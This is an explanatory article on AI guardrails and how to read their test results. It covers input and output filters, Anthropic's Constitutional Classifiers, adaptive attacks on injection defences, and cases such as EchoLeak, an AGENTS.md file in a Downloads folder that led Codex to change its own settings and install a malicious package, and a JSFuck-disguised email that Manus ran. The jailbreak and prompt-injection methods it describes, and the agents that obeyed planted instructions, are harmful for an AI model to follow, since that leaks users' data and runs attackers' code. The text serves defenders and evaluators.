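| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen displays | Everything the screen leaves out | The user or a member of staff | A person's judgment |
| Sandbox and network limits | Files, programs and connections | What the data means, and harm through a permitted route | Whoever runs the computer or the network | Fixed |

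Trained refusals cover only what the model's developers thought it should refuse, and they can fail when a request differs enough from the training examples. The shop's model may refuse to explain how to commit a burglary, but nobody trained it to refuse a refund on day 60.

That rule's wording is fixed in the system prompt, but the model has to work out how it applies to each conversation, so a persuasive customer may get around it. If the developer puts the same rule into the payment code, the code enforces it by comparing two dates.

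An input filter protects only the route where the developer installed it. Zhang and colleagues divide the handling of a request into eight stages, from the user's message to the delivered reply. Retrieved documents enter during the third stage and tool results during the fifth. The shop's filter checks the customer's message at the first stage, so the stranger's comment and the courier's remark never pass through it. It would be wrong to report that the filter missed them.

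An output filter can run too late to stop a harmful action. The shop's assistant pays a refund before it writes its reply, so blocking the reply would keep the customer from reading about the refund but would not undo it.

A check on the refund tool would run early enough to stop a refund. It can reject an excessive amount, but it can't tell whether a customer's claim about a cracked kettle is true.

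An employee who approves large refunds can notice things that no rule covers, but she relies on what the approval screen shows. If it shows the customer's name and the amount but not the passage that led to the request, a €400 refund caused by a stranger's comment will look like any other.

Sandbox and network limits apply regardless of what the model writes, but only on the computer or network where someone has set them up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which a hostile email made ChatGPT's research agent send private data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker's address. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring of its own computers might have recorded nothing.

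Testers sometimes switch guardrails off on purpose. The web address of CyberScoop's September 2026 programme *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* summarises its main point, which is that recent sandbox escapes happened in tests of models' hacking abilities with the guardrails off. Such an escape is a failure of the sandbox and isn't evidence about the filters the testers had disabled.

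Natanzi and Tang separate deterministic controls, which always treat the same input the same way, from measures that make the model itself more robust. A developer can read the code of a fixed rule and work out what it allows, but can only test a learned judgment by trying examples and counting the mistakes. Fixed rules can still be wrong, as when a payment check let through an amount that was "not a number".

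The shop can change most of these levels itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an application's operator controls its tool formats, sandboxes, retrieval and policies, and should assume that the model may follow any hostile instruction that reaches it.

### Why the bare model and the product give different results

Suppose a tester sends a request about chemical weapons to a model through its API and gets an answer. Another tester types the same request into the company's chat app, and the app blocks it. Both reports can be accurate, because the first tester may have tested only the model's trained refusals, while the second tested them together with the company's system prompt and filters.

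Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much filters help in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The model alone blocked 14% of them. Adding one filter on its input and another on its output raised that to over 95%.

The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so the set was unusually hard to resist. The result doesn't mean that Claude answered 86% of plainly worded requests.

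Another test used prompts from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier version of the filters. In this test, 14% of the attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model, compared with 86% in the other test. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions. An input filter lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%.

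A chat app can be less safe than the API because it may add web search, memory or tools, all of which give hostile text new ways to enter. A company can also run filters on its API, so a tester who used the API still has to find out which filters were on.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations based on the list, and the filters learn from those examples. The rules are in plain words, but the filters apply them by learned judgment. The output filter scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

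Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The researchers estimate that about 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions. None of the 113 reports they sent in contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make a product almost useless. The later version, which blocked over 95% of attacks, was far more practical. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But Sharma and colleagues tested it with a prepared set of attacks, not with people trying to win money.

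One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an error in the code that should have acted on the flag let participants receive up to 128 more tokens.

The 2025 output filter checked each reply without the question that led to it, and further testing found attacks that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successor filters that check the question and the reply together.

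To save money, the final design first checks every conversation with a probe of the model's internal activity, like Ye and colleagues' probe. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the software then combines the two scores.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each design, this time with eight questions. The researchers counted a weakness as serious when one method got detailed answers to more than five of them.

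| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters, a cheap one first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design's refusal rate comes from a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. The design flagged one query in 2,000. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the share of legitimate queries it would have blocked could be lower.

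The improvements in cost and refusals are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Its abstract reports a 40-fold saving, but that is relative to the most expensive design in the table, and the saving over the 2025 design is about 29-fold. The paper also compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But when the team rebuilt the 2025 design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

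It's less certain that the final design is harder to beat, because the evidence is a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average. But if each attempt had the same small chance of success, the team would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

Nobody in the programme got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final design. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

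An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that had got past the older filters, it scored 49% and 32.3%.

All the designs in the table cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who gets burglary advice from Claude has got past its trained refusals, but has not beaten these filters, because Anthropic didn't train them to block that subject.

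### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. It also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

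Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking retrieved text, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive one.

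Separate filters did little better. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, depends on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the test and 95% of the time when they did.

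On a selected group of tasks and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that stops an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

The shop shouldn't expect 90% of its dishonest customers to succeed. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a customer normally wouldn't see. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could beat a defence at all, not how much work it would take. Readers also can't use the figures to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks and a success rate depends on how testers count attempts.

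The filters behind these results had a different job from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. A prompt injection can look like an ordinary office request and be harmful only because the wrong person wrote it. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can't flag such text without blocking many more honest messages.

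The two teams also counted success differently. Nasr and colleagues mostly counted attacks on single tasks, while Anthropic looked for one method that worked on most of its questions. Constitutional Classifiers weren't among the 12 defences, so it's unclear how they would do against the same attackers.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, within limits, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most people who try to cheat a kettle shop probably use attacks of this kind.

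### EchoLeak: one attack and four checks

EchoLeak, the 2025 attack in which a hostile email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data through an image link, got past checks at several levels. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, names four of them in the discoverers' own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through the attack step by step, which makes it possible to see what each failure contributed:

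| Check | Level | What its failure contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | Input filter, learned | The hostile email reached the model |
| Removal of links to outside sites | Output filter, fixed rule | Copilot's reply could contain an outside address with private data in it |
| The content security policy, a list of sites from which the page may load images | Network limit, fixed rule | The data left as soon as the reply appeared, without a click |
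| Naming the sources of an answer | Information for the user | The reply didn't mention the hostile email, so the user had little reason to suspect it |

If the classifier had caught the email, the attack would have ended there. If the link filter alone had worked, the email would still have misled the model, but the data could not have got out. If the content security policy alone had worked, the attacker would have needed the user to click a link. The missing source made the theft harder to notice but didn't help carry it out.

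Copilot put an outsider's email into the same context as the company's internal documents, and it had no rule at all to stop the email's instructions from applying to them. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text strictly separate and labelling it, so that the model doesn't treat it as a source of instructions. There was no human approval either, because Copilot was only answering a question.

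Microsoft officially describes the flaw as "AI command injection", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. That term describes what the email did to the model but leaves out the link filter and the content security policy.

Researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and it was made public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The product was in real use, but Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers.

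### What three filters add up to

A developer might hope that an attack which gets past one filter will be caught by the next. Suppose the shop installs three filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, a miss by one filter makes a miss by the others no more likely, and the share that gets past all three is:

*10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%*

Now suppose that the three filters learned from similar examples, and that 8% of attacks are of a kind that none of the examples included. All three filters miss those attacks. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so its other misses amount to 2% of all attacks and fall among the remaining 92%. If those other misses are independent, the total is:

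*8% + 92% × (2/92)³ ≈ 8%*

With 50 hostile chats a day, the independent filters would let one through about every 20 days. The filters with the shared blind spot would let through four a day. The shop couldn't tell the two cases apart by testing each filter separately, because each would miss 10% of attacks in both. It would have to send the same attacks to all three filters and count how many got past them all.

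Extra filters also block more honest customers. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of honest chats, and these mistakes are independent too, the share that at least one filter blocks is:

*1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%*

The shop has 9,950 honest chats a day, so the filters would block about 295 of them. They could stop at most 50 hostile chats, so about six in seven blocked customers would be honest. If all three filters made their mistakes on the same honest chats, they would block only about 100.

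Cunningham and colleagues found signs of such overlap in real filters. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of two language-model filters agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger filter's. Combining the probe with the larger filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model filters. The probe and the filters had learned from similar examples, but the probe works on the model's internal activity instead of the text alone.

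The refund cap probably shares even less of a blind spot with the filters, because it takes no account of wording.

The 0.1% figure applies to a mixed collection of attacks, not to someone who keeps trying. A customer who finds one message that gets past all three filters can send it again every day or publish it. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. EchoLeak's discoverers found a separate way past each check, so they didn't need the checks to share a blind spot.

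### Working out which check failed

When a harmful request or reply gets through, the shop's staff should check the log for each guardrail that could have stopped it. They need to know whether the guardrail received the harmful text, what result it gave, and whether the software acted on that result.

If the stranger's comment never went through the input filter, a better filter for customers' messages won't help. The developer has to send retrieved text through a filter as well, or stop indexing comments.

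If the filter received the comment and gave it a low score, the supplier can retrain the filter. The shop can also lower the blocking threshold, but the filter will then block more messages from honest customers. If the filter flagged the comment and the assistant used it anyway, the developer has to fix ordinary code. Similarly, Anthropic did not need a better classifier to stop those 128 extra tokens.

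A tester without access to the log has to rely on the replies. When a filter blocks something, the software usually displays a standard message or stops the reply partway through. The model generates a trained refusal itself, so the wording often varies between attempts. Ten identical refusals therefore suggest a filter, though a system prompt can also include fixed wording for the model to use when it refuses.

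If a staff member approved a bad refund, the log should also include what the approval screen displayed at the time, because the screen may have left out the detail that would have made them refuse.

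## What a reported success rate tells you

Suppose a supplier offers the kitchenware shop a new input filter with an advertised attack success rate of 1%. A persistent attacker could still beat that filter most of the time, although the shop, which gets 50 hostile chats a day, might expect only one successful attack every two days.

The shop can't use the figure until it knows what the supplier counted, how many tries each attacker had, whether attackers could change their approach, who judged whether an attack worked, and which other guardrails were on.

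### What the testers counted

If the supplier's testers made 50 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and succeeded 50 times in total, they succeeded in 1% of their 5,000 attempts. They could have got answers to anywhere from 1% of the requests, if all 50 successes were on the same request, to 50%, if each was on a different one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" in jailbreak research usually means the share of goals that the attacker reached, such as getting help with a phishing website, although the term suggests a share of attacks. They found that researchers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish.

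A success rate can also be the share of attack strategies that worked. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven paid experts spent 144 hours writing prompt injections. They submitted 2,894 strategies, and 386 (13%) worked against at least one model. Different strategies may have worked on different models, so the rate for any single model may be lower than 13%.

The choice of test cases can matter more than the model. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), GPT-4o mini with no added defence resisted all 40 attacks from an existing test set, but 18 of 40 newly generated attacks (45%) succeeded. The new cases had different tasks, goals and success criteria, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the increase. Even resisting all 40 attacks is weak evidence of safety. If each attack had a 7% chance of working, 40 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time.

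Some test cases are harmless requests rather than attacks, and a model that answers them hasn't failed. Chouldechova's team looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, each meant to break AI companies' usage rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the team thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

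### A hundred tries at 1%

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 1%, a customer who tries 100 times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

But testers would also measure 1% if one task in a hundred always fell to the attack and the other 99 never did. More attempts would then change nothing. There are many possibilities in between, such as a tenth of the tasks falling to one attempt in ten. The table gives the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds at least once:

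| Attempts at each task | Every task falls 1% of the time | 1% of tasks always fall, the rest never | 10% of tasks fall 10% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% | 10% |

A supplier who tried each task once would report 1% in all three cases, but the shop would need different repairs. If an attack works every time on only one task, such as a refund for a particular product, a developer can probably find and fix that weakness. If it works occasionally on every task, the shop has to limit the number of tries or the damage from each success.

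The formula doesn't apply when the attempts aren't independent. If a developer sets the model to always choose the most probable token, resending the same message will usually get the same reply, so an attacker has to change the wording.

The last row of the table comes from a real comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang's team reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG, an established method that adds a computed string of characters to the request. They ran GCG for 500 steps but judged only one reply per request. For their own method, they changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words and collected 392 replies to each request. A scoring program then picked the most promising reply for the judge.

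A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things. Huang's method may still be better, but GCG would have needed 392 tries too for a fair comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests and 49 replies to each request at each randomness setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to work on any one try, but it gave some requests that had practically never worked a small chance on each try, which added up over 49 tries.

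They also tested repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each of Chu's 160 requests from an older Llama 2 model, at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on this model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who claims a sophisticated new jailbreak on the basis of many tries should show that it works better than simply repeating the request.

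A developer can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces an automated attack program, reports results for one attempt and for ten. If the rate barely rises, a few tasks are probably weak. If it rises steeply, the shop should worry about customers who keep trying.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The crudest way to use many attempts is to repeat the same message. Attackers can also adapt their messages based on what failed. Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defences they tested with adaptive attacks, which also do well against models with no added defence.

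*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, as an agent that reads hostile text while doing office tasks. A familiar fixed attack, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed in all 420 tasks. Another fixed attack, which imitates the role labels in the context, worked in 33%. Of two programs that could rewrite the attack about 250 times, one succeeded in 40% of tasks and the other in 70%.

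A developer and a critic of the model could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them, 0% or 70%. Not all of the difference comes from the rewriting, because the two programs worked on a smaller set of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them with another model.

*PISmith* reports a similar contrast for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. All the fixed attacks failed, while the program that learned from its results reached a 95% success rate.

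A success rate also leaves out what the attempts cost. *SecPO* (2026) reports that after a model was trained against prompt injection, the average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 109 to 227, and the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude whatever the attacker spent on failed attacks. An attacker would lose money spending $34.90 to get one £20 refund, but not if the same message could be reused in hundreds of chats.

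### Who decides that an attack worked

Because there can be thousands of replies to read, researchers usually use a program, often another language model, to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the program makes mistakes.

Suppose a customer tries to get an undeserved refund, and the shop's assistant replies, "Your refund is on its way," but never calls the refund tool. A judge that reads only the reply will count the attack as a success, even though the payment log would show that no money moved. In their tests, He and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, which is a better method when the goal is an action.

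It's harder to judge whether a forbidden answer is useful to the person who asked for it. Mei and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, found that commonly used judges count some made-up answers as successful jailbreaks. Attacks that confuse a model with strings of nonsense may produce more of these answers, and so score higher than they should. Huang's judge even flagged replies that contained only a special marker, such as the end-of-text marker, and Huang's team removed those replies.

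The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be:

*reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that are equally easy to attack, with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. On the first model, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, those shares are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%, and a reader would think the second model was less safe.

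Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining a request for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The judges' overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, so researchers have to check a sample of decisions by hand for each model and each attack.

The judge's mistakes matter most when few attacks succeed. If the filter supplier's judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the reported success rate will be 1% even if the filter stops every attack. If the judge misses half of the successes but never counts a failure as a success, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%.

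### Which guardrails were on, and did the product still work?

The supplier may have tested its filter in front of a model that already refuses most attacks, and the shop's model may refuse fewer. The supplier should also publish the success rate for the same attacks with the filter off. A 1% success rate with the filter on is impressive if the rate was 40% with it off, but not if it was 1.2%.

A product can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. A shop assistant that refused to answer anyone would have a rate of zero. In *The Devil is in the Context*, adding CaMeL to GPT-4o mini cut the attack success rate on the new cases from 45% to 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of its users' tasks.

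An attack on an undefended agent may fail because the agent isn't capable of carrying it out. The stronger of He's two rewriting programs hijacked an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters in 17.5% of tasks, against 70% for Qwen3.6-27B. The Llama model also completed only 40% of ordinary tasks, compared with 94% for the Qwen model, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task as well. But competence can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b completed only 51% of ordinary tasks and the program still hijacked it in 92.5% of its tests.

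### More successful attacks, weaker defence

Companies sometimes advertise the number of attacks they have tried instead of a success rate. For example, a supplier might say that it trained its filter on thousands of successful attacks, which sounds reassuring.

Developers do train models this way. They let an automated program attack their own model, keep every attack that works, and train the model to resist those attacks. He et al. compared two such programs, PISmith and an older one called RL-Hammer. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks.

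They used three attacks that neither copy had met in training, two of which could rewrite themselves about 250 times. They reported the result of whichever attack did best. Later they did the same with their own program, PIPETTE:

| Attack program | Practice tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |
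| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith looked like the better attacker, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. He and colleagues think both older programs found a few tricks and kept reusing them, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Each program has a feature meant to encourage variety, but these features respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it passed their variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

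To test this, the team grouped the attacks by technique and measured how well the techniques in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's also stopped improving early. The collection from PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new technique, reached about 0.6. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers haven't checked its scores against human judgment. They also don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

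*AutoPI* (2026) gives another example in which the attack method with the higher success rate found less variety. In an evaluation called ASPIRE, that method found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, fewer than a third as many as the other method.

The difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks is less certain than it looks. As shares of 40, they are 47.5% and 27.5%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the two results came from independent samples, the usual 95% interval for the gap would be:

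*0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.21*

The interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the data are consistent with a very large difference but also, just barely, with no difference.

But both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so the samples weren't independent, and the interval depends on how many tasks only one copy failed. If the PISmith copy failed all 11 tasks that the RL-Hammer copy failed, plus eight more, the interval would be about 8 to 32 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. If the two copies failed entirely different tasks, the interval would be about −6 to 46 points. Some tasks are probably easy to hijack in either copy, which would make the correct interval closer to the narrower one. Neither interval accounts for luck in training, since a second training run on the same attacks might produce a stronger or weaker model.

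The team repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but outside the main comparison the gaps were only one or two tasks (11 against 10, 8 against 6, and, in the opposite direction, 5 against 6). If each comparison were a coin toss, PISmith's attacks would produce the weaker defence in at least three of the four about 31% of the time.

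The study gives good reason not to treat the number of successful attacks as a measure of safety, though it doesn't show that collecting more attacks does harm. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports the result under the subheading "The bigger pile lost". The bigger collection did give a weaker defence than the smaller one in that test, but PIPETTE's collection was the biggest of all and gave the best defence. Help Net Security suggests asking a supplier how many distinct techniques its tests covered, how the agent held up against hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its job.

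The 40 test tasks were also the same known weak spots as before, so the rate for ordinary tasks could be much lower than 47.5%.

### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

A laboratory success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone will attack the shop. People use records of real incidents to estimate that, and prompt injection is rare in those records. It ranked first in the expert vote for OWASP's 2026 list, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had been based only on the 6,639 incidents.

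The number of incidents under a heading depends on at least four things:

*recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share that someone reports × share filed under that heading*

OWASP's "defense effect" explanation is mainly about the success rate. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the danger is still there, and companies are working to hold it off. Security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what specialists worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm.

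If that is right, the vote and the data don't conflict, because the vote would describe the risk to an application without defences, and the incident count would describe the risk that remains after companies have spent money on defences. A company with no defences should then give the vote more weight than the incident count.

But Invicti goes too far when it states that low incident counts mean the defences are working, because we'd also expect low counts if prompt injection were rare. By Invicti's reasoning, OWASP could move any feared but rarely recorded attack to the top of the list. Invicti's claim is also in some tension with that of Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, who told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The two claims could both be true if companies mostly rely on limited permissions and other controls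 outside the model.

Companies may also fail to report injections. A customer can often see that an answer is wrong, but a user whose assistant has sent his emails to a stranger may never find out. His employer may have no log connecting the leak to a web page, and a company that does find the cause may prefer to fix it quietly. This would also help explain why misinformation shows the opposite pattern. According to Help Net Security, voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of the incident record.

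The vulnerability databases that OWASP drew on may also be a poor fit for this kind of attack. They exist mainly to list flaws in particular products, so that users know what to update, and a prompt injection against one shop's assistant may not belong to any product with a version number. They also include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them, such as EchoLeak, so an entry doesn't necessarily represent an attack on a real victim.

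OWASP's entries overlap, so a recorded injection may appear under another heading, such as sensitive information disclosure if it leaked customers' addresses. OWASP also couldn't sort 1,075 of its 7,714 records, about 14%. Reports that give no detail beyond someone having tricked an AI may be especially common among them.

Finally, the voters could be overestimating how many people attempt prompt injection. Specialists read researchers' striking demonstrations, but a criminal may find it easier to steal a password.

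Different evidence would test each explanation. If defences keep the number down, companies' logs should contain many blocked attempts, and similar applications with weaker defences should have more successful attacks. If companies fail to report injections, a confidential survey or a legal duty to report them should uncover many more. To check the labels, researchers could classify a random sample of the 7,714 records, including the ones OWASP left out, by the component that failed first. To find out how often people attempt injections, they could run decoy assistants on the public web and count the hostile instructions that arrive.

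OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish it from the other explanations. The shop can get more useful figures from its own logs by counting how many hostile instructions reach its assistant in a month, how many of them the assistant follows, and how many of those lead to a payment.

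## Reported cases restated, and who could repair each

The six questions apply to news reports as well as to the kitchenware shop's logs. Four of the cases below made news in October and November 2026. The other two, involving a car dealer's chatbot and an airline's, are older, but people still cite them as examples of what goes wrong when companies let an AI talk to customers. Each case is followed by a sentence that could replace the headline.

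### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with that name to give coding agents instructions for a project. This one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction to install function-color, a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the installation. According to TechRadar's headline, the file had tricked AI agents into running dangerous malware.

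The customer's agent never finished installing the package, so the headline fits only the tests that Forever ran afterwards, which Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes. When the researchers opened OpenAI's Codex in a folder with the file and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The new settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other folders also run the attacker's command.

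The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. About half the time, the file got the agent to send its traffic through a server they controlled, which gave them the user's login token. They found Claude much harder to fool, but the 90% and 50% rates don't measure how much harder, because the two files had different goals.

Codex had two guardrails on. It follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The model also refuses a short request to install the package, but it accepted one inside a long, dull document.

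Nobody knows who wrote the file or how it reached the customer. The researchers assume that a browser saved it from a website, since a web page can put a file in Downloads without a click. The attack also works only if someone starts an agent in that folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code was started there more than 1,300 times. Forever's customers pay for software to monitor their agents, so they probably use agents more than most companies do.

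The researchers wrote, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch," because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. There is no programming mistake to correct, but OpenAI could change the design so that Codex never trusts Downloads, or always asks the user before it edits its own settings. Browser makers could ask before saving a file with that name. Until OpenAI or the browser makers make such a change, users have to keep their agents out of the folder.

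> A coding agent followed an unknown person's instruction file in a Downloads folder and started installing malware, which security software blocked. In later tests, OpenAI's Codex followed the file more than 90% of the time.

### The email that Manus flagged too late

Another headline from October 2026 was TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Infobae's Spanish headline was *Basta un correo electrónico para engañar a un agente de IA* (2026), which means "One email is enough to deceive an AI agent". Both articles are about a test that the security company Salt Labs ran on Manus, an agent that can read its user's Gmail.

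The researchers first sent an email containing a hidden instruction, which Manus reported as malicious. They concluded that the agent had tried to obey and that a separate safety mechanism had stopped it. They then looked for an instruction the mechanism wouldn't recognise, and eventually succeeded with JSFuck, a rarely used way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. Manus decoded the text, ran the code on its server, and only then warned the user.

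First the model followed instructions in an email, then the safety mechanism failed to recognise the disguised code in time. If the developers only updated the mechanism to recognise JSFuck, another disguise might still work. They could get more lasting protection by requiring the user's approval before running code from an email, or by running it where it can't reach the user's accounts.

Salt Labs ran one basic JavaScript statement, and the damage from a real attack would depend on what the code could reach. TechRadar adds "potentially disastrous consequences" to its headline and gives the example of an email that makes an agent forward every message containing the word "password", which Salt Labs did not do. Neither article reports how many attempts the researchers made with the final version, so the success rate is unknown.

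Salt Labs disguised a harmless line of code in an email, and the Manus agent ran it before warning its user. The method no longer works.

### The attacker who used a jailbroken model

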